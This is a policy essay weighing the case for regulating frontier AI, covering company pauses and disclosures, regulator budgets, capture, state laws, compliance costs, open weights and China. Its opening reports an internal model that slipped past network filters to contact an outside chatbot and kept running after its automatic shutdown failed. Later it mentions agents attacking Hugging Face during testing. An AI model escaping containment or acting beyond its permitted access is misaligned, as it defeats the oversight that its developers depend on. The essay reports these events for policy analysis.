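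A more serious pause followed an incident on September 20, when an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training that model.

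The same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

OpenAI lost time and money through those decisions, which is real evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. The decisions are weaker evidence that restraint comes early enough, because both pauses followed a failure. Neither pause lasted more than about two weeks. Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing or staging some releases,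 but that neither was stopping.

Anthropic's record on disclosure is similarly mixed. In its August risk report, it revealed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months, for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from February (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst.

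The same report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because faster research leaves everyone less time to prepare for the next model. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, and the financial news service Benzinga repeated this to investors in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

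The public statement was not false, since a factor of 1.97 is less than two, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The public learned of the discrepancy only because Anthropic gave METR access. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but it also set the terms. For another METR review, published in October, Anthropic could veto publication, and the reviewers worked only from its internal risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR (2026) has reported that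 outside reviewers also found gaps in a company's internal monitoring of its AI agents. A company that expected an embarrassing result could decline to invite outside reviewers.

### The case that self-regulation and courts suffice

Defenders of the present arrangement have a better argument after these events than they had a year ago. OpenAI gave up training time and delayed a product. Anthropic disclosed its own mistakes and received bad publicity for them. Employees, who see what outsiders can't, seem to have real influence, since OpenAI's researchers helped to hold back a model. The companies closest to the frontier, whose behaviour matters most, also tend to score best on keeping promises. Companies can revise their practices within weeks of an incident. The September shutdown took hours, but OpenAI reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of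 a halt order.

The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to take precautions, and it lets them choose which ones. They know their models best, so courts do not have to work out in advance what every developer should do. The largest developers are rich enough for the prospect of damages to matter. For harms of ordinary size, this is a strong case for relying on liability, and special rules for frontier models might add little.

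The case for relying on company incentives, voluntary promises and liability is much weaker for catastrophes. Damages can't compensate people who have died, and the arithmetic of the $10 billion firm still applies to smaller developers. Good behaviour by the leading companies doesn't bind the others. If OpenAI pauses but xAI, which failed the July ratings, does not, the public still faces whatever risk xAI's models pose.

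It is also hard to know how voluntary the companies' restraint in 2026 was. OpenAI announced that it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and the Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Future of Life Institute noted that five leading companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. California can now fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, so some of these promises are no longer purely voluntary. Companies might behave worse if they stopped expecting regulation.

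OpenAI no longer presents its internal practices as optional. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it did not say that a government should impose the requirement. An agreement among the companies might work instead, and would address racing more directly than any single company's pause. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Companies may therefore need a government's permission to make such an agreement.

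## Whether governments can regulate frontier AI competently and fairly

Even if companies will not reduce the risk enough on their own, governments might do no better. Officials may know too little to write and enforce good rules. Companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, or politicians may use their power over AI companies for purposes that have little to do with safety. The evidence of 2026 supports all three worries to some extent. Britain has built a capable testing body, but its US counterpart lacks money and leadership, and the EU has strong legal powers but few people to use them. The Pentagon has also used an existing power against a leading American developer, and courts have disagreed on whether this was legal.

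### Whether officials know enough

A regulator has to find out what a new model can do, often in the few weeks before release, and judge whether the developer's safeguards will work. This takes computing power, early access to models, and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

The main US body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI has good access to models. According to ExecutiveGov, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with weakened or no safeguards. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that it receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British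 counterpart gets.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the cost of each task that the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI. It put the total at $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version. At the institute's figure of about $350,000 per technical employee, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and leaves nothing for computing. The institute is arguing for a bigger budget, and some of the tasks, such as promoting American standards abroad, aren't safety testing. But the administration itself has requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

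CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in. In October the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News found critics who fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, and other people who hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre money.

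Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Its first trends report drew on tests of over 30 models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). As a research organisation, however, AISI can tell ministers that a model is dangerous but cannot order a company to withhold it.

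Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has had the power to demand documents, examine a model down to its source code, order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more. Pour Demain, a European nonprofit, recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The office has struggled to recruit, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of its staff had left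 for AISI.

The AI Office started quickly, sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about their safety incidents. Checking the answers will be harder. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three nonprofits and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask that the EU be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. It is also unclear, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, which is how the Hugging Face attack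 began.

Supporters of regulation can reply that most of this ignorance comes from small budgets. AISI has shown that a government can hire people who test frontier models well, and $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. A regulator also doesn't need to know everything the developer knows, because it can require the developer to produce evidence and then check the important parts.

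I find that reply convincing about what governments could do and much less so about what the US can do now.

 

AISI warned in July that lower-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)), so an underfunded tester may offer false reassurance. If Congress required CAISI to license models now, CAISI would have to either approve them with little scrutiny or delay them for months.

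### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Large AI developers could do this by supporting rules that they can afford to follow but start-ups can't, or by getting rules weakened.

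Lobbying is the most familiar method of regulatory capture. In 2023, *Time* published documents, obtained through freedom of information requests, showing that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. By the time the documents were published, OpenAI's chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI may have been right about GPT-3, and arguing a case is not in itself capture, but at the time the public saw only the calls for regulation and not the lobbying.

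Companies also gain influence by supplying expertise that officials lack. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Officials who both test companies' products and defend those companies abroad have a reason to hope that the products are safe.

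Companies can also gain influence over government when staff move between the two. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI is good at its job largely because of experience like this, since few people outside the companies have worked on frontier models. But an official who hopes to return to a company may hesitate to offend it.

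*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024), the best-known study of capture in AI policy, draws on interviews with 17 policy experts about how industry influences US rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are the impressions of a small group, and they do not measure how much any law changed. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak, lopsided or absent regulation. An industry can capture a government by persuading it to do nothing, although opponents often cite capture as a reason not to regulate.

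Companies and their allies also put large sums into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The *New York Times* reported in February that Meta was beginning a $65 million effort in state races. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums were raised or promised early in the campaign and are not final spending. The pro-industry groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), so money alone did not decide the result. But Anthropic is also a developer with commercial interests, and a rule it supports deserves the same scrutiny as one its rivals support.

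Regulatory capture is a good reason to distrust rules that only the largest companies helped to write, but it is a weaker reason to have no rules, because companies would then decide everything themselves.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious recent example of a government using its power against an AI developer began with a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. After talks failed in February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label can exclude a supplier's products from military contracts, including those held by other contractors.

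The government argued, in part, that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, because they are accountable for it and a software company is not. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since a supplier could in principle change or restrict a system that soldiers depend on.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a February statement that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He also noted that the Pentagon had threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act. That threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, even though the designation classed it as a danger. In court, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views.

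In August, a federal court in California agreed that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by a 2–1 vote, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

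The Pentagon was entitled to buy from another company if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but the designation goes well beyond that. Almost any developer that updates its models can influence them, so a broad reading of the appeals court's reasoning would let the Pentagon designate nearly all such developers.

Critics of regulation can fairly ask how the same officials would use a licensing power. Delaying a model's release would cost a company sales to every customer, not just the military. But the Pentagon did not need an AI safety law to do any of this. Blocking such laws would leave the existing powers in place, while a law that listed the permitted grounds for a decision might protect companies better than the present system.

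### Secret criteria

Companies and the public can't tell whether the government applies a rule fairly if they don't know the rule. Under President Trump's June executive order, security agencies use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments, as Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) explains. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing those models either.

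Taking part is voluntary, and the government has no formal veto over a release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. But the Anthropic dispute gives companies a reason to worry about what might follow if they declined, which makes the secrecy matter more. Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. WilmerHale notes that officials reportedly briefed leading developers before the order came out, and a start-up without those contacts would have found it harder to prepare.

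Results have also become harder to see. Budd, a Republican, wrote in June about reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and asked the White House to allow publication where possible. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But NIST lists some newer items from the centre, including one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to uplift studies that is open for comment until February 2027.

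The government has good reasons to classify its test problems. A detailed hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. But the government could still publish what kinds of ability it tests for, the level that triggers a review, how long the review may take and what happens afterwards.

### Safeguards against incompetence and abuse

Publishing the criteria would answer the objection to secrecy most directly. Outsiders could also spot abuse more easily by comparing how officials treated similar models, and independent researchers could point out bad tests.

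A right of appeal mainly protects against abuse of power. It is useful only if officials must give reasons for their decisions and a judge can suspend those decisions quickly. Anthropic was still in court more than eight months after Hegseth's announcement. A company of its size can survive a delay that long, but a start-up waiting for permission to release its only product might not.

Independent auditors let a regulator draw on specialist knowledge without employing all the specialists itself. But they can worsen regulatory capture if developers choose and pay them, as the signatories of the White House accord are now doing, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge developers for the cost. Wei and colleagues recommend further protections against capture, including more technical expertise in government,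 independent funding for research, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society groups.

Expiry dates limit the damage from outdated compute thresholds, loopholes won by lobbyists and powers that officials have misused. If a law lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it, none of these will last indefinitely by default. But lobbyists get another chance to win loopholes at every renewal, and a deadlocked legislature can let a good rule lapse.

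## What regulation could cost in innovation, competition and national advantage

Rules that make AI safer can still do more harm than good. They take up staff time, delay useful products and may discourage investment. They can also protect big companies from small rivals, or slow AI development in one country while it continues in another. The fourth premise of the case for regulation is that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. For disclosure laws like California's SB 53, the costs that have been estimated are tiny compared with what frontier developers earn and spend. Licensing could cost far more, mainly through delay. Limits on open-weight models would also have significant drawbacks, but these are harder to quantify.

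### Compliance and delay

One of the few estimates of the work needed to comply with a frontier law comes from a critic. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The method is weak, and New York has since amended the law. But even at $1,000 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost only $2.81 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the company took in $2.81 million about every 22 minutes.

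Supporters of regulation have produced similar estimates. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the nonprofit assumed five extra staff working for about five months at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation and documentation. The total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the estimated €2 billion investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundredth as much computation, the share was 1.34%. The analysis predates the final Act and assumes that companies already do much of the necessary safety work.

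Official estimates of compliance burdens may also be unreliable. The US Commerce Department once proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter, which it expected to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that industry groups called this far too low. It also cites federal auditors who found one official paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Still, an estimate for a frontier law could be wrong by a factor of ten and make little difference to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

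People also cite much higher cost estimates for the EU's AI Act, such as 6–10% of investment or even 17% of development costs, but these are not for frontier models. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that they are for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants.

Paperwork estimates leave out the cost of safety measures. A law that required monitoring like OpenAI's, with its 20% computing overhead, would cost far more than one that only required companies to describe their monitoring. Existing laws could also become more expensive. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that as California puts SB 53 into practice, it faces choices such as how detailed safety frameworks should be.

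Delay could cost more than the paperwork. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $59 million for each day of the quarter. If all this growth came from new models, and an approval process had held revenue at its old level for 30 days, Anthropic would have lost about $1.8 billion. If only a tenth of the growth depended on new models, the loss would still be about $180 million, more than 60 times the paperwork figure. Society would lose less than Anthropic, because some customers would buy from a rival or buy later. But users would also wait a month for a better model, including some defenders looking for flaws in their own software.

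These figures allow a rough test of the fourth premise. If eight developers each spent $2.81 million a year on disclosure, the total would be about $22.5 million. Preventing one $1 billion incident every 44 years would cover that. A month's delay that cost $1.8 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.36 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much either kind of rule reduces risk, but disclosure would have to reduce it very little to be worthwhile. A licensing system is worth its cost only if its tests are good enough to catch dangerous models.

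### Differing state laws

Companies also complain that they have to follow a different law in each state, though the laws on frontier models are fairly similar so far. California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York amended its law to match California's, so that the heavier duties apply above $500 million in revenue. It also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

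The state laws still differ in some ways. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework".

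The second description fits the current costs better. A developer can write one framework, meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere and hire one auditor. The audit adds an expense but does not duplicate another state's requirement. The laws could still diverge, because New York's regulators can write detailed rules while California relies on its legislature to update definitions.

The patchwork of state laws is a bigger problem for other kinds of AI than for frontier models. FREOPP's *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State* counts 1,561 AI bills introduced in 45 states by March 2026. Many will never pass, and their subjects range from companion chatbots to training data. President Trump argued in his order against state AI laws that 50 different regimes would be especially hard on start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill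 Battle*. That worry is reasonable for a small company selling chatbots nationwide, but it is a weak objection to frontier laws that reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Congress could remove the remaining differences by overriding state laws, but whether that would be an improvement depends on what it put in their place.

### Innovation

Some of the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from French labour law. French companies take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to study how companies respond in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. Their data covered 182,347 firms, according to IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*.

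They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Small firms near the threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists also looked at what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets. Firms usually respond to such growth by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past it. Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and his co-authors estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%. The harm was confined to incremental patents, because firms that expected to cross the threshold anyway had reason to pursue bigger innovations.

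The French result does not apply easily to a handful of AI developers. No company at the frontier is likely to hold its revenue below $500 million to avoid publishing a safety framework. The French duties also grow with the payroll, so they discourage further growth even in firms well past the threshold, but a framework costs about the same to write at $1 billion of revenue as at $50 billion. Licensing is more like the French case because a delay costs a company more as its sales grow. If every new model needed approval, developers would also have a reason to release fewer models with larger changes in each, so new dangers would emerge less gradually and testers would have less warning.

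The other common comparison is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. In a working paper that year, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the US before and after that date. Relative to the US, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Those are large effects, but the data cover only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strict enforcement would be.

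Later studies of other outcomes found smaller effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews research finding that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% and data storage by 26%, but raised production costs by only 0.1–0.6%. Small firms bore most of the cost, and large ones benefited from the resulting concentration. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, while about five to eight developers fall under SB 53. The GDPR's record is therefore a good argument for exempting small developers, but much weaker evidence of how large ones would respond.

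Investors have not visibly pulled out of frontier AI since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, and Nolan reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Rapidly growing demand for AI could have hidden a modest effect of the law, but probably not a large one.

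Regulation might even increase the use of AI. A hospital cannot inspect a frontier model itself, and it may hold back from using one if the only assurance comes from the company selling it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the lack of rigorous outside scrutiny already "inhibits confident deployment" in high-stakes settings, and that good audits would encourage both investment and adoption. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. Several of them also work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits. A careless audit might raise trust in AI without making it safer.

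Some free-market groups accept mandatory disclosure partly because its costs are modest. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's estimates, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the research group fast.ai, thinks the main danger of controls on development is the power they would give to a few companies. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) in reply to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. In his view, a government that insists on such a guarantee therefore has to deny people access to the model itself and let them use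 only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

People inside the company would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster, so their advantage would keep growing. Others who wanted power would try to steal the weights, train their own model or get a job at the company. Howard expects the most powerful technology to end up with the richest or least scrupulous people. He thinks licensing makes this worse because newcomers need permission to compete and people seeking power have a reason to capture the licensing board. He would rather regulate risky uses and support open models, so that many more people can work on defences.

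Part of this has come true without licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted some of their best models to selected organisations, and both have stronger models they have not released. Cost alone keeps most competitors out. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how rising training costs limit frontier experiments to organisations with very large budgets, and finds that open models only partly lower the barrier. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which he thought any company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford; far fewer could afford $1 billion or more.

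Blocking regulation would therefore not prevent concentration. Licensing could still add to it, though, because a start-up may not survive a long wait for approval. Much depends on which companies the threshold covers. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, since hundreds of models will probably have passed that level by 2030. A revenue threshold like the one in California and New York avoids most of this problem, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

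OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, which weakens one step in Howard's argument. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratory, which is much closer to what he was arguing against.

### Open-weight models

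Open-weight release is the most direct remedy for the concentration Howard describes, but it is also the hardest kind of release to regulate. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can block a newly discovered jailbreak for everyone at once, ban an abusive customer or switch the model off. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, including an attacker, can keep using that copy even if the developer publishes a safer version or a court orders the developer to take the file down.

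Safety measures for open-weight models therefore have to work before release. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It also made the model less helpful to people who use such skills to defend networks. The change doesn't seem to have done Moonshot serious commercial harm, since the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

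The safety benefit was also limited. Even after the removal, the new model is far better at hacking than the previous one, which scored only 33%. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program well, and a developer cannot remove that knowledge without ruining the model for ordinary work. Others may also be able to train the missing material back in, as researchers did with the DNA model Evo 2.

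A government could forbid companies to release the weights of models above some level of danger. That would keep the most dangerous new models from spreading through published weights, but it would also reduce outside research, leave fewer cheap alternatives and increase dependence on a few companies. The ban would bind only the companies the government can reach. An American ban would not have prevented Moonshot from publishing Kimi, and it might have left American businesses that want an open model with little choice but a Chinese one.

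### The argument about China

Many opponents of regulation worry most about losing to China. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that costly state rules will hobble America's effort to lead in AI, and FREOPP warns that most state bills will make AI harder to build in the US while China advances. If the strongest AI brings military and economic power, even a small delay could be dangerous. This argument rests on the assumptions that rules would slow American developers substantially, that China would slow less, and that the American lead is small enough for the difference to matter.

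China's best open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones, and Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba claimed its new Qwen4-Max rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The US has a much larger lead in computing power, with about 75% of the total in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers compared with China's 15% or so, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A few thousand hours of paperwork will not erase the American lead in models, but a licensing system that delayed each American model by half a year might, at least among the models customers can buy.

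A delay in release need not delay research, however, because a company waiting for permission to sell a model can still use it internally and train the next one. Limits on training would do much more harm in a race. A duty to secure model weights would improve safety and could even protect the American lead, because China would gain far more from stealing a leading model's weights than from an American company's compliance costs. Of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, they did worst on protecting weights.

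China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. For public chatbots, this is closer to licensing than anything in SB 53, and Chinese companies have still built models within months of the frontier. But the rules mainly concern political content and exempt models not offered to the public, so they do not show that China would accept costly limits to prevent a catastrophe. China is also competing to write the rules for other countries. Tanner and colleagues note that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

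If both governments accepted similar limits, neither would have to choose between safety and its competitive position. The US and China took some steps towards this in 2026. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

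These talks make it harder to argue that China will never accept any restraint. But they do not yet give American officials a reason to rely on Chinese restraint, because neither country has agreed to a specific limit or a way to check the other's compliance. Until both do, the argument about China is a strong one against rules that would slow American training for long periods, but a very weak one against requiring disclosure or better security.

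## Whether to act before the evidence is complete

The fifth premise of the case for regulation is that acting now is better than waiting for firmer evidence. This depends on how likely the danger is, what could go wrong in the meantime and how much officials would learn by waiting. The case for acting now is strong for rules that cost little and produce evidence. Rules that restrict what companies may build or release are harder to justify early, because they cost more and mistakes in them do more damage.

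### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma as a choice between entrenching bad rules by acting too early and leaving society exposed by waiting. The dilemma arises because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Hong's laboratory trial, for example, tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released better ones by the time the results came out.

In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, wrote that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists, "it might be too late to make them". This version of the problem leaves out the harm that a bad early rule can do, so it sounds more like an argument for acting. The panel does not call for action, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments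 "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

The panel also calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Governments could remove some of its causes, which waiting alone will not fix. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Few organisations have paid for the realistic tests that advanced models now require, and there is no common standard for studying how people use models after release.

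The precautionary principle is one answer to the evidence dilemma. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But this version sets no threshold for how likely the damage must be to justify a measure. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these stronger versions give no guidance, because regulation has risks too. Banning a model might delay a medical discovery, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid both the model and the ban.

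Cost-benefit analysis is another way to decide whether to act before the evidence is complete. An analyst estimates how likely each outcome is and how much it matters, then chooses the policy with the best expected result. Analysts often ask only whether a rule is worth adopting on today's evidence. To address the evidence dilemma, they must also compare adopting the rule now with adopting it later, and account for what officials would learn by waiting.

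### What a year of waiting could cost

Suppose a rule costs $5 billion and completely prevents a certain harm. If officials wait a year, they will find out whether the danger is real. If it is not, they save the $5 billion. If it is, there is a 30% chance of a $100 billion loss during that year, and they still need the rule afterwards.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Acting now means a loss of 5 whatever happens. Waiting means an average loss of *p* × (0.3 × 100 + 5), or 35*p*. Acting now is therefore better if *p* is above 5/35, or about 14%. Someone who thinks the danger is probably not real should still act now if they put *p* at 20%, but should wait if they put it at 10%.

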